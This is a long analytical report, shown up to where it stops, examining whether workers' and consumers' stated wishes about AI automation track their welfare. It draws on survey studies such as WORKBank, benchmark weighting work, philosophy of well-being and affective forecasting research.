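# When People's Wishes about Automation Diverge from What Improves Their Lives

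## Wishes, choices and welfare: what it would mean for one to track another

An automation wish is what a person says they want an AI system to do, or not do, in their place. A nurse may want software to write up the shift notes but want it kept out of conversations with patients' families. Researchers now collect such wishes in surveys, and some propose that developers and employers build and deploy AI to match them. The proposal assumes that granting people's stronger wishes improves their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them, more than granting their weaker ones. That could be false, since people might want automation that leaves them worse off or refuse automation that would help them.

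### From a rating to a welfare weight

One recent paper turns the assumption into a formula. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how much each question in an AI benchmark should count. A benchmark is a set of test questions on which developers score their models, and the usual score is a plain average. Haupt and colleagues treat the score as an incentive: a designer announces weights, an AI lab spends money to raise its weighted score, and the designer wants the spending to go where society benefits. For a single question the best weight comes out as

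$$v^* = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

where $w$ is the social value of better performance on the question, $x$ is how cheaply the lab can improve, $s$ is the noise in the score and $r$ is the lab's aversion to risk. When noise is small, $v^*$ is close to $w$. In every case it is proportional to $w$, so any error in the welfare figure passes straight into what the lab has reason to work on.

Haupt and colleagues derive the welfare weight $w$ from WORKBank, a survey of 1,500 workers who rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to automate tasks. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, groups such tasks into broad activities like scheduling work or interpreting information for others. For each of 24 activities, the researchers compute the share of tasks rated 3.5 or higher. A language model then reads each benchmark question and ranks the five activities an AI would most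 need to answer it. To get the question's welfare weight, the researchers multiply the five activities' shares by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 in rank order, add them up, and rescale the results to run from 1 to 5. They build a parallel score for augmentation (AI helping a person who still does the task) from how much human involvement workers want to keep.

Of the 317 questions in the main comparison, 52 are mathematical, and each of these ranks below at least one general-knowledge question when both scores count. Other things equal, a lab using these weights would have less reason to improve at mathematics. The ranking depends partly on how the scores are calculated. If the five activities count equally, the new automation ranking correlates with the original at only 0.33. With a different language model as judge, the correlation is 0.67. The result for mathematics held when two human annotators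 labelled a subset of 28 questions.

Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that worker preferences do not capture all of social welfare and leave out considerations such as consumers, students and safety. Those caveats concern whose welfare counts, but they also assume, without testing it, that a worker's rating is a fair stand-in for that worker's own welfare.

### Four things that come apart

A hypothetical payroll clerk spends an hour a day answering colleagues' questions about their payslips and rates that task a 5. The rating records what the clerk says they want. It doesn't show whether the clerk would switch on a chatbot that did the job, or how the clerk would feel a month later, when the day might be calmer or just emptier. Even a calmer day might not make the clerk's life better if colleagues no longer had a reason to stop by.

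In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) points out that preferences, in the economist's sense, rank alternatives, while wants and wishes do not. A clerk can rate six different tasks a 5, which leaves an employer unable to tell where to start. Preferring something is also different from thinking it better for oneself. In Hausman's example, a woman prefers that one party win the Senate while correctly believing that the result won't affect her interests. Similarly, the clerk might want the chatbot because colleagues would get answers at night. Choices also depend on beliefs about what is available. Someone who would rather have had one quiet morning a week may pick the chatbot because it never occurred to them that the employer would agree to the quiet morning.

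Hausman also notes that nobody simply prefers two scoops of ice cream to one. The preference depends on how large dinner was, whether the person is on a diet, and whether the ice cream is likely to drip on a good suit. Strictly, people rank whole situations. "Automate the payslip questions" is underspecified in the same way. The clerk's rating of 5 applies to an imagined situation, with some use for the freed hour and some level of pay, but a scale from 1 to 5 does not record which situation the clerk imagined.

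Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, draw the same distinctions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, revealed preferences (inferred from behaviour), ideal preferences, interests or values. He asks whether an artificial agent should do what its user intends or what is good for the user. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the field mostly aims at satisfying preferences. They warn that an aggregate of people's reported preferences may not track their welfare, and a national average of automation ratings is such an aggregate.

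### What a disappointing wish means on each theory of welfare

Suppose the chatbot works as promised and the clerk feels flat. Whether the clerk is worse off depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes all three and the standard objections to them.

For hedonists, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham's version measures each experience by its intensity and duration. On this view, if the clerk's days are duller than before, granting the wish did harm, however strong the wish was. A researcher would need to measure little besides experienced well-being, or how people feel during an activity. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their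 writing a word. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things, not only to feel as if they are doing them. If he is right, handing a task to AI could make a person worse off even when their mood stays level. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from activities they believe to be valuable in themselves, so hedonism can explain why the intuition against plugging in is so strong and so useful.

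Desire theories look like the natural home for anyone who builds welfare weights out of ratings. On these theories a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, explains that on the standard version the wanted state of affairs only has to come about, and the person need not feel anything. So the clerk's flatness, taken alone, does not cancel the benefit. But desire theorists usually count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood imagines someone who wants snow in the mountains purely for a coming ski trip and then has to cancel the trip. It snows, and does that person no good. Many automation wishes look like the wish for snow. People want AI to do the invoices so that they can leave at five, and if the employer fills the hour with other work, the wish has come true and the benefit has not arrived. (Someone who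 just loathes invoices is in a different position, since being rid of them may be the whole point.)

Misinformed wishes cause desire theorists more trouble. In another of Heathwood's cases, a person craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what the person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Heathwood also suggests that they could leave the theory unchanged and say that eating the pie is good in itself but bad on balance, because it frustrates many later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. On either reply, the person's current craving does not determine what is good for them overall.

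Judging welfare by what people would want if they were better informed also has a problem, which James Griffin illustrated with caviar. Someone who would love caviar after learning to appreciate it gets nothing from eating it now. Similarly, an employer who automated a task because a better-informed worker would have wanted it might be giving the actual workers something that does them no good.

Objective list theories hold that some things, perhaps knowledge or friendship, are good for a person, and not merely because the person enjoys or wants them. The clerk's lost contact with colleagues could count as a loss even if the clerk never minded, and learning a skill could count as a gain even if the clerk would happily have handed over the task involved. Critics find this elitist, since the list applies even to people who neither enjoy nor want what is on it. Some philosophers respond with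 a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or fulfil a desire. Someone can accept an objective list theory and still oppose all interference with how other people live.

### Preferences as evidence

Survey researchers can't wait for philosophers to settle what welfare is, but they may not have to. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare cannot simply be the satisfaction of preferences, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that this is true even of informed and rational preferences. But when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are still reliable evidence of what is good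 for them, whichever theory of the good is true.

Some philosophers still hold the stronger view, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. The dispute matters less for automation wishes than it might seem, because a survey rating is not by itself an informed preference. Even on the stronger view, someone would have to show that the two agree.

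In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch sets out the conditions under which, on Hausman's view, a person's choices count as evidence of their well-being. The person must have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, be competent to judge what serves their well-being, and be aiming at it. Hersch gives the example of someone who drinks a glass laced with arsenic. They might not know what arsenic is, they might be too frail to judge whether dying is good for them, or they might drink it knowingly, as the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. Wishes about automation can fail each of these conditions. A worker rating tasks for a system they have never used may have only a vague idea of the alternatives. A worker may misjudge what the task does for them. Or the wish may be for the customers'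 sake, in which case it could differ from what is good for the worker without anyone having made a mistake.

To check these conditions without a theory of welfare, Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures equally well, including life-satisfaction surveys and diaries in which people reconstruct the previous day and how it felt. Where those measures disagree with preferences, Hausman's account gives no reason to favor preferences. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best evidence available.

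Both objections seem sound. They mean that nobody can assume people's wishes about automation are good evidence of their welfare, though they don't show that the wishes are bad evidence. Finding out requires comparing the wishes with other signs of how well people are doing.

### Tracking, with numbers

Wishes track welfare to the extent that fulfilling the stronger wishes improves lives more than fulfilling the weaker ones. Suppose a worker rates four tasks, the employer can automate exactly two, and we know what each automation would do to the worker's welfare, although nobody would know this in practice.

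| Task | Wish to automate it (1–5) | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3 |
| B | 4 | −2 |
| C | 2 | +1 |
| D | 1 | −4 |

An employer who follows the ratings automates A and B, for a net change of +1. An employer who draws two tasks from a hat gets −1 on average over the six possible pairs. The best pair is A and C, at +4. So there are five points to gain over chance, and the ratings deliver two of them:

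$$\frac{1-(-1)}{4-(-1)} = \frac{2}{5}$$

The table shows both kinds of error. The worker wants to be rid of B but would be worse off without it, and has little wish to hand over C, even though doing so would help.

The two-fifths figure depends heavily on where the line between automated and unautomated tasks falls. The ratings put the tasks in the right order except that B and C are swapped, so the rank correlation between wishes and welfare is 0.8. If the employer could automate only one task, or three, the swap wouldn't matter, and following the ratings would achieve all of the available gain. But if the employer can automate two, the line falls between B and C, as it does with the 3.5 cut-off that Haupt and colleagues use. Wishes can therefore correlate well with welfare and still be a poor guide to a particular decision.

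Tracking also depends only on the order of the effects, not on whether they are positive or negative. If all four effects were negative, the ratings could match their order perfectly, and the employer would still do harm by automating any of the tasks. Even with the effects in the table, automating A alone, at +3, would leave the worker better off than automating the two tasks they most wanted gone.

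All of this assumes that effects add up, so that automating A and C together changes welfare by the sum of the two separate changes. Often they don't. Suppose A and C are the only tasks that bring the worker into contact with customers. Automating either one is a relief, but automating both leaves the worker alone with a screen all day, so the pair changes welfare by −2 instead of +4. The best pair is now A and B, which the ratings had already picked, so the same answers now capture all of the possible gain instead of two fifths of it. Interactions can also raise welfare. Automating one task may free only ten minutes, too few to be useful, while automating four frees an afternoon. Ratings of single tasks don't capture these interactions, and asking about combinations soon becomes hopeless, because a worker with twenty tasks could hand over ten of them in 184,756 different ways.

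Derek Parfit used an imaginary drug to show a problem with measuring welfare by adding up fulfilled desires. The drug is free and always available and gives no pleasure, but anyone who starts taking it wakes every morning with a powerful craving for it. Each dose fulfils a strong desire, so by a simple count the addict's life keeps improving, yet few people would choose that life. A tool that people come to need because they have used it could fulfil many wishes in much the same way.

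### Three sources of divergence

Mistaken prediction is the most familiar reason that wishes and welfare diverge. A wish about automation usually contains an affective forecast, a guess about how a future event or activity will make one feel. The clerk expects to feel relieved but ends up bored. An illustrator dreads an image generator but enjoys the work more once the generator has taken over the backgrounds.

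Circumstances can also shape the wish itself. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people form or change them in response to limited options, often without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. He may be right about how monastic life will feel, in which case comparing his forecast with his later mood would reveal no error.

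Finally, a wish can come true on terms the person did not imagine. Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. Midas chose his own wording, but a worker who fills in a survey usually has little say over the terms, because the employer decides what happens to the freed hour, whether pay stays the same and who answers for the system's mistakes. The worker could predict perfectly how an afternoon without invoices would feel and still not get one. More self-knowledge would not help here, but a more specific question might. A person could sensibly give a 5 to "automate the invoices and go home an hour earlier" and a 1 to "automate the invoices and take on a second list of clients".

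## What people say they want automated

The ratings that Haupt and colleagues turned into welfare weights come from WORKBank, a survey that a Stanford University team ran between January and May 2025. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) selected the tasks in O\*NET that people do on a computer at least once a month. They recruited US workers through LinkedIn and through Prolific and Upwork, where people find paid online work. After they dropped occupations with fewer than ten respondents, they had 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

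Each worker described their job in a short spoken interview, then rated tasks they had done in their own occupation. Before each rating, workers reported how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed the task, "without thinking about salary". Shao and colleagues wanted people to have these possible losses in mind when they answered the main question. That question supposed that an AI system could "do this task for you completely" and asked "how much do you want it to do it for you?" The answers were 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely). Workers who chose 3 or higher then ticked their reasons on a list of six.

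A further question, on augmentation, reads: "If an AI system were to assist in this task ..." Shao and colleagues call the range of answers the Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3 human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners judged how far the AI of early 2025 could do each task and how much human involvement the task required.

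### What the workers answered

The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The averages rarely showed strong feelings either way, with 7.11% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6.16% averaging 2 or less.

The tasks workers most want automated are mostly clerical. Tax preparers gave booking client appointments a 5.00, and payroll clerks gave recording pay adjustments for earlier errors a 4.60. The lowest ratings included 1.50 from travel clerks for tracing lost baggage, 1.60 from editors for writing text, and 1.67 from librarians for classifying and cataloguing books, though an outsider might consider cataloguing a chore. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker in that sector wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of the workflow but added "No content creation".

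Workers most often wanted automation to free up time for high-value work, a reason they selected in 69.38% of the responses rated 3 or higher. They cited repetitiveness and better quality in 46.6% each, and stress in 25.5%. They wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) and of tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22), though both correlations are fairly weak.

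Shao and colleagues then combine the workers' wishes with the experts' judgements of what AI could do, which sorts the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire for automation | AI capability, early 2025 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.13% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.64% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.68% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.56% |

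Shao and colleagues describe Green Light tasks as prime candidates for deployment, urge caution about Red Light tasks, and want more research effort to go to the R&D Opportunity zone. As in the worked example with four tasks, a lot depends on the cutoff between high and low desire. The two high-desire zones hold 55.8% of the tasks, though only 46.1% average above 3, so the zones must use a slightly looser cutoff, perhaps one that includes tasks averaging exactly 3. That choice moves roughly a tenth of all tasks from low to high desire.

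Shao and colleagues also compared workers' wishes with what companies are building. They used a language model to match startups backed by the investor Y Combinator to tasks, and 41.0% of the matches fell in the Red Light or Low Priority zones. They call this a mismatch, but those two zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so the startups seem more indifferent to workers' wishes than opposed to them.

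The ten occupations with the highest average desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of unmet demand. It could also mean that what people say they want is a poor guide to what they will use, or that few people work in those occupations.

### Averages over people who disagree

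Workers in the same occupation often gave very different answers about the same task. Shao and colleagues measured this with a regression that adjusts for demographics and attitudes to AI, then splits the remaining variance in the ratings into variance between tasks (0.066) and everything else (1.254). Only about 5% of the remaining variance is between tasks. They read this as confirmation that the tasks really do differ. The differences do seem real, but they are small, so the number of people who rated each task matters.

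The survey collected 7,016 ratings before filtering, so the 844 tasks can have at most about eight each on average. If a task has eight ratings, and everything that isn't a difference between tasks behaves like independent noise, the share of the variation in task averages that reflects the tasks themselves is roughly

$$\frac{0.066}{0.066 + 1.254/8} \approx 0.30$$

The other 70% comes from which eight people happened to answer. The extremes of the ranking are the least reliable. On these figures, the true averages of most tasks lie within about half a point of the middle. Only ten tax preparers took part in the survey, so a new group would very likely rate appointment booking well below 5.00.

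Shao and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on 238 "high-signal" tasks. The share of variance between tasks rose from 5% to about 40%, and the four zones kept roughly the same proportions. The higher share offers limited reassurance because they had picked tasks on which workers agreed with each other and whose averages were far from the overall mean. That selection raises the share regardless of how much the tasks really differ. The zones could also keep their proportions even if many individual tasks were in the wrong zone.

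The workers may have answered carefully and still disagreed. Two accountants can differ on whether to automate the preparation of financial statements because one finds it absorbing and the other is bored after doing it four hundred times, and each might be right about their own case. Even if every worker wanted exactly what was best for them, a national average could be a bad guide to what any one of them should hand over. A manager would learn more by asking each worker directly.

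### What a rating leaves open

The 46.1% figure treats ratings above 3 as wanting automation and ratings below 3 as not wanting it, but 3 is labelled "moderately". A worker who picks 2 is saying that they slightly want the AI to do the task, and one who would give up a day's pay to keep a task has no answer stronger than "not at all". Counting only tasks whose average reached "a lot" would put the share that workers want automated at 7%, using the same data.

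It's also unclear whether the scale measures how strongly people want automation ("How much do you want it") or how much of the task they want automated ("entirely"). Someone who badly wants help with the dull half of a job might reasonably answer 5 or 3.

Workers also have to imagine a system that can do the task completely, without being told whether it makes mistakes or who is responsible if it does. Some probably don't accept that it could do the task. In the interviews, 28.0% expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI at work, and 45.0% of those people doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable. They may give a task a low rating because they expect the system to get it wrong, rather than because they want to keep doing it themselves. That objection would go away if the system turned out to work.

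Workers also have to imagine how automation would affect pay and staffing, and how the saved time would be used. The prompt about job loss raises the possibility but doesn't tell them whether it would happen. Two payroll clerks who find pay corrections equally tedious might answer 5 and 2, because one imagines a shorter queue at the end of the month and the other imagines the department losing a clerk. Averaging their answers would hide the fact that they had different outcomes in mind.

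The most popular reason for wanting automation, that it would free up time for higher-value work, deserves some suspicion because it is a prediction about what the employer will do with that time. Workers who tick "this task is repetitive or tedious" are reporting something they know from experience. The employer might use the freed time to assign more of the same work, or decide that fewer people can now do it. Shao and colleagues take the pattern of reasons to suggest that AI could remove low-value and burdensome tasks, and so support workers rather than replace them. They may be right, but the survey can only show that workers hope for this.

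Besides freeing time for higher-value work, workers could select as reasons that the task was repetitive, stressful or difficult, or that automation would improve quality or help them handle more output. No option mentioned going home earlier or working at a slower pace. People who wanted the time for themselves had to leave that out or count it as "higher-value work", so the 69.38% doesn't separate those who wanted to work more from those who wanted to work less.

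### Wanted or needed

Shao and colleagues report workers' answers on the Human Agency Scale as the level of human involvement workers want. On that reading, equal partnership (H3) is the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations, and workers want more human involvement than the experts think necessary for 47.5% of tasks. Shao and colleagues expect this gap to cause friction as AI improves.

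The question, though, is about how much collaboration "would be needed". A translator may believe that a contract needs a human check and still wish it didn't. Another may believe the AI could manage alone and want to keep translating anyway. If both answered the question as worded, they would report their beliefs, and their wishes would not show up. The experts answered on the same scale, so the gap between them and the workers could be a disagreement about facts. The workers may know of complications in the job that the experts have never seen, or the experts may know more about what AI can do. Shao and colleagues list workers' limited awareness of AI's abilities among the survey's limitations.

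In a follow-up question, workers who thought that at least moderate collaboration was needed could tick reasons why. Most of the options are facts about the task, such as that it needs specific domain knowledge, but one is that it involves high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control". So some workers may well have answered the main question with their wishes in mind. In that case, the answers mix beliefs and wishes in unknown proportions, and so do the augmentation weights of Haupt and colleagues, which treat the answers as wishes.

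Later researchers have read the same item both ways. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of desired collaboration. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first paper, treats it as a measure of perceived feasibility. The item's wording fits the feasibility reading better.

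### Pointless tasks and enjoyable ones

Those two papers make finer distinctions than WORKBank about how a task feels. Ghia and colleagues asked whether people want to automate the parts of their jobs that seem pointless to them. The anthropologist David Graeber had argued that many people hold "bullshit jobs" that even they consider useless, and the study applied his idea to single tasks. Workers rated how far they agreed that a task feels pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, that it does nothing for the organisation's goals, that they do it only for bureaucracy or appearances, and that they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider. The five answers correlate closely enough to be combined into one score.

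The analysis covers 620 ratings of 171 tasks by 202 US workers. It holds the task and occupation fixed, so it compares people who rate the same task. For each standard deviation increase in the pointlessness score, the wish for automation rises by 0.39 points on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). This fits the wide disagreement in WORKBank between workers rating the same task. The link could also reflect mood, since someone fed up with their job may call everything in it pointless and want all of it automated.

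The wish to be rid of a task that feels pointless seems as likely as any automation wish to be a good sign of welfare, but automating the task may not be the best response. Loan processing and drafting legal documents scored high on pointlessness, yet Ghia and colleagues note that such tasks may still serve purposes the worker doesn't feel, such as compliance or accountability. Losing those would mostly affect other people. For the worker, dropping a task can bring as much relief as automating it. If nothing important would change without a weekly report, it may make more sense to stop writing it. A worker who rates its automation at 5 could be just as happy with that, and wouldn't have to check the AI's version each week.

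Ranjit and colleagues start with the tasks AI is likely to affect. They call a task exposed if it scores in the top quarter of an index that matches tasks to AI patents, so exposed tasks include some that AI would only speed up. They surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks, using 33 questions about meaning that covered topics such as happiness, freedom and relationships. To extend the results to the whole economy, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, play a worker in each occupation and answer the same questions for 10,131 tasks.

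Exposed tasks scored slightly higher on happiness (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and on freedom in how people do them (0.11). They also called for more new ideas (0.29). Tasks with low exposure involved more in-person contact (0.23) and more awareness of other people's emotions (0.21). On this evidence, the tasks exposed to AI are not mainly drudgery. Similarly, in WORKBank, workers' wishes correlate with experts' capability ratings at only 0.17. An employer who automated whatever AI does best would therefore take away a lot of work that people like.

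The differences are small, however, and they come from simulated workers. GPT-4o's ratings were on average 1.10 points away from the real workers' ratings, only a little more than the workers differed from each other. Averaging over thousands of tasks shrinks random errors, but not errors with a pattern. If GPT-4o tends to rate creative-sounding work as making people happy, and AI patents also cluster around creative and technical work, the result would appear whether or not it was true. To guard against this, Ranjit and colleagues repeated the comparison with the human ratings of the 171 tasks. The two comparisons agreed on six of the seven differences they highlight, including happiness and freedom. The exception was the need for new ideas, which had been the largest difference in the simulated ratings.

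These two papers almost certainly report the same survey, so their findings don't independently support each other. Both have 202 workers, 171 tasks, 22 occupations and 12 sectors. In both, the workers' average age is 42.6, 61.9% are women, and 46.94% work full time. The five pointlessness questions are also the first five of the 33 questions about meaning. Neither paper states that the data are shared. If this group of workers is unusual, both findings are affected.

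### Wishes outside work

People also hand over tasks at home, where no employer decides how the saved time is used. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 uses of AI agents, which are programs that can take actions for their users as well as answer them. The uses cover nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen use from each. The wording is close to WORKBank's but settles one of its ambiguities. The survey asked people to suppose that an AI could do the task completely, and then asked "how much of the task would you want it to do", with answers from none to the entire amount.

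On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much of a task people wanted automated, travel came first with an average of 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51, with 31.8% of answers in that area being "none". Overall, 15.0% of answers were for automating the entire task and 16.0% for automating none of it. The travel tasks include chasing a lost bag, which is close to the task that WORKBank's travel clerks most wanted to keep. Wheeler and colleagues don't report a figure for that task alone, but travellers may well feel differently from clerks about it, since it is an errand for them but may be a chance for the clerk to help someone.

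With other factors held constant, trust in the AI is by a wide margin the strongest predictor in the survey of how much automation people want. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, goes with 0.47 more points of desired automation. People also rated how worried they would be that life would become "less exciting or fulfilling" if an AI could fully perform the task, and each extra point of worry goes with 0.08 fewer points. Someone extremely worried about fulfilment therefore wants about 0.3 points less automation than someone not worried at all, while the same distance on the trust scale goes with a difference of 1.9 points.

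So people do consider fulfilment, but their answers depend far more on whether they think the AI will do the job properly. This comparison may slightly understate the role of fulfilment, because the model also controls for how much people want the AI to take the lead, and someone who fears an emptier life would probably want it to lead less. Still, trust concerns the quality of the result. A person can be right that an AI would write a good birthday message to their sister without having thought much about what it would be like to stop writing those messages.

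People also rated how much the results of each task affect their "long-term well-being or identity", which is close to a direct question about welfare. These ratings had no detectable relationship with how much automation they wanted. People may still have answered thoughtfully, because a task's importance can be a reason either to automate it or to keep doing it oneself. Someone might want an AI to manage their medication because the stakes are high, and refuse to let it keep their journal for the same reason. So how much someone wants a task automated can't be taken as a sign of how much the task matters to their life.

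People who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation of it. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show why. They may want more because they now know what it is like, which would be close to the informed preference that philosophers ask for. The wish may instead have come before the use, since people who like the idea of automating a task are the first to try it. Or they may have got used to the tool and now find the task harder to face without it, as with the craving that Parfit's imaginary drug produces. These explanations are even harder to tell apart because Wheeler and colleagues counted people who had never done a task as people who had not used AI for it.

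Willingness to pay is a rough check on whether the ratings measure how strongly people want something. People who wanted more automation were more likely to be willing to pay something for it. But among those who would pay, a higher rating didn't predict a larger amount after controlling for expected savings and other factors. The median offer was $10 for a one-time service and $5 a month for a subscription.

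In their own words, people often described arrangements that a single number can't express. In 66.2% of the 2,156 usable answers, they wanted the AI to help or work alongside them, in 48.0% they wanted it to carry out the task, and in 25.6% they wanted both. One person wanted an agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues emphasize this wish to keep the final say, but people asked for it explicitly in only 8.8% of the answers, although others may have taken it for granted.

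The respondents are not typical of the public. All had used AI, 61.9% viewed it positively, and most used it several times a week or more. People with less experience might want less automation, or more of it for worse reasons.

### After the survey ends

Participants' answers in these surveys did not affect which tasks they kept, and the researchers did not follow up to find out whether the tax preparers got their appointment software or how their weeks went afterwards. Wheeler and colleagues recommend longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, to see whether users keep drawing the same boundaries after an agent has worked well or failed. That would be worth knowing, but it would show how wishes change, not whether fulfilling them helped people. Someone who still wants the automation a year later may be better off for it, or may have forgotten what they got from doing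 the task.

The surveys do not directly test whether automating the tasks people want automated improves their lives. To do that, researchers would have to record people's wishes, randomly choose which tasks an AI takes over, including some that people wanted to keep, and then measure how people fare with and without the change. If automating tasks rated 5 helped people more than automating tasks rated 2, their wishes would track their welfare, at least for those people and on that measure. The choice must be random because if employers automated only the tasks that workers asked them to, everyone might end up happier, but researchers could not tell whether automating other tasks would have helped just as much.

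## How well people predict which activities will make them happy

A randomised test of that kind would be better evidence than any survey, but psychologists have spent decades studying a closely related judgement, called affective forecasting. They ask people how a future event will make them feel, then ask how they feel once it has happened. The payroll clerk who expects relief from a chatbot is making this kind of forecast, so other people's mistakes are a reasonable guide to the mistakes the clerk is likely to make.

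### What forecasting studies find

Some researchers question the same people before and after an event. Others compare "forecasters", who only imagine the event, with people who live through it. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) describes an experiment in which college students competed for a hypothetical date. Every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and winners were happier on average than losers. But the forecasters expected losing to hurt more than it did. When the researchers offered a herbal drug that supposedly lifted mood, forecasters who imagined losing asked for a larger dose than actual losers did.

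People often predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad, but overestimate how strongly they will feel and for how long. Psychologists call this overestimate the impact bias. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied first-year students whose university was about to assign them to houses at random. On a seven-point scale, the students predicted that their happiness a year later would average 5.96 in a desirable house and 3.43 in an undesirable one. The actual averages were 5.45 and 5.37, a gap of 0.08 points compared with the predicted 2.53.

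The students had based their forecasts mainly on features that differed between the houses, such as location and looks. Their happiness depended much more on their social life, including the roommates who would move with them to whichever house they got. Someone who compares tasks could make the same mistake. The clerk may be right that payslip questions are more tedious than data entry but still overestimate how much losing them would help, because the manager, the colleagues and the pay stay the same.

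One of the two best-supported explanations of the impact bias is focalism, the tendency to think only about the event in question and forget everything else that will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) explain in *Affective Forecasting* that football fans who imagine their team winning don't think about next week's deadlines or the car that needs fixing. Their forecasts become more moderate if researchers first ask them to think about such things.

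The other explanation is that people don't foresee how well they will adjust. They make sense of what happens to them, and an event they understand soon feels ordinary. They also rationalise bad events, mostly without noticing. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) showed in six studies that people overlook this capacity and so overestimate how long bad events will upset them. In one study, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had turned them down than if a panel had, a difference they had not predicted. This was presumably because one interviewer is easier to dismiss.

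People can fail to foresee how they will adjust when they refuse automation as well as when they wish for it. A librarian who dreads losing the cataloguing may feel fine within a few months, though on an objective list theory the librarian could still have lost something of value. Wilson and Gilbert also report that people rationalise harder when they can't undo a decision, and are often happier with it as a result. If so, contentment a few months after a compulsory rollout is weak evidence that the rollout was good for people, since they would have tried to make the best of it even if it wasn't.

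### Miswanting

*Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2006) describes wanting as a prediction of liking. People "miswant" when they want something and then don't like it, or avoid something they would have liked. The idea doesn't cover wishes about automation that people have for someone else's sake, since those aren't predictions of their own enjoyment.

People often want the wrong things because they imagine the wrong event. Gilbert and Wilson give the example of someone who turns down a party because they picture a harpist and silver trays, when the actual party has cheap beer and hula hoops and they would have loved it. Woodzicka and LaFrance asked women how they would react to sexually harassing questions in a job interview. The women mostly expected to feel angry, and 28% said they would confront the interviewer or leave. Other women then faced the same questions in what they believed was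 a real interview. Their main reaction was fear, and none of them confronted the interviewer or left.

Imagining the wrong situation is probably a bigger problem for automation wishes than the impact bias. Survey respondents have to imagine the system they are rating, and experiments described later in this report show that people misjudge even how much time AI saves them. Wilson and Gilbert point out that someone who imagines the wrong situation can be wrong by any amount and in either direction. So correcting for a general tendency to exaggerate would not help much.

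People can also be wrong about what they will want even when they know exactly what they will get. In a study by Read and Loewenstein, people chose snacks in advance for three Mondays and tended to include their second favourite for variety. When the day for the second favourite came, they were disappointed, because after a week they wanted their favourite again. A worker who asks for more varied tasks could be making the same mistake.

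A person's current mood can distort a forecast too, since people can't always tell where a feeling comes from. Someone who fills in a survey at the end of a bad week may blame their exhaustion on invoicing. Thinking carefully doesn't reliably prevent bad forecasts. When Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, those first asked to think about their reasons were later less satisfied with their choice than the others.

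### How much of the bias comes from the question

The main objection to this research is that psychologists have often asked people to predict one thing and then measured another. In a typical study, people imagine that a candidate has won an election and say how happy they will feel "in general". After the election, the researchers ask how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the result. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that people take the first question to be about the election.

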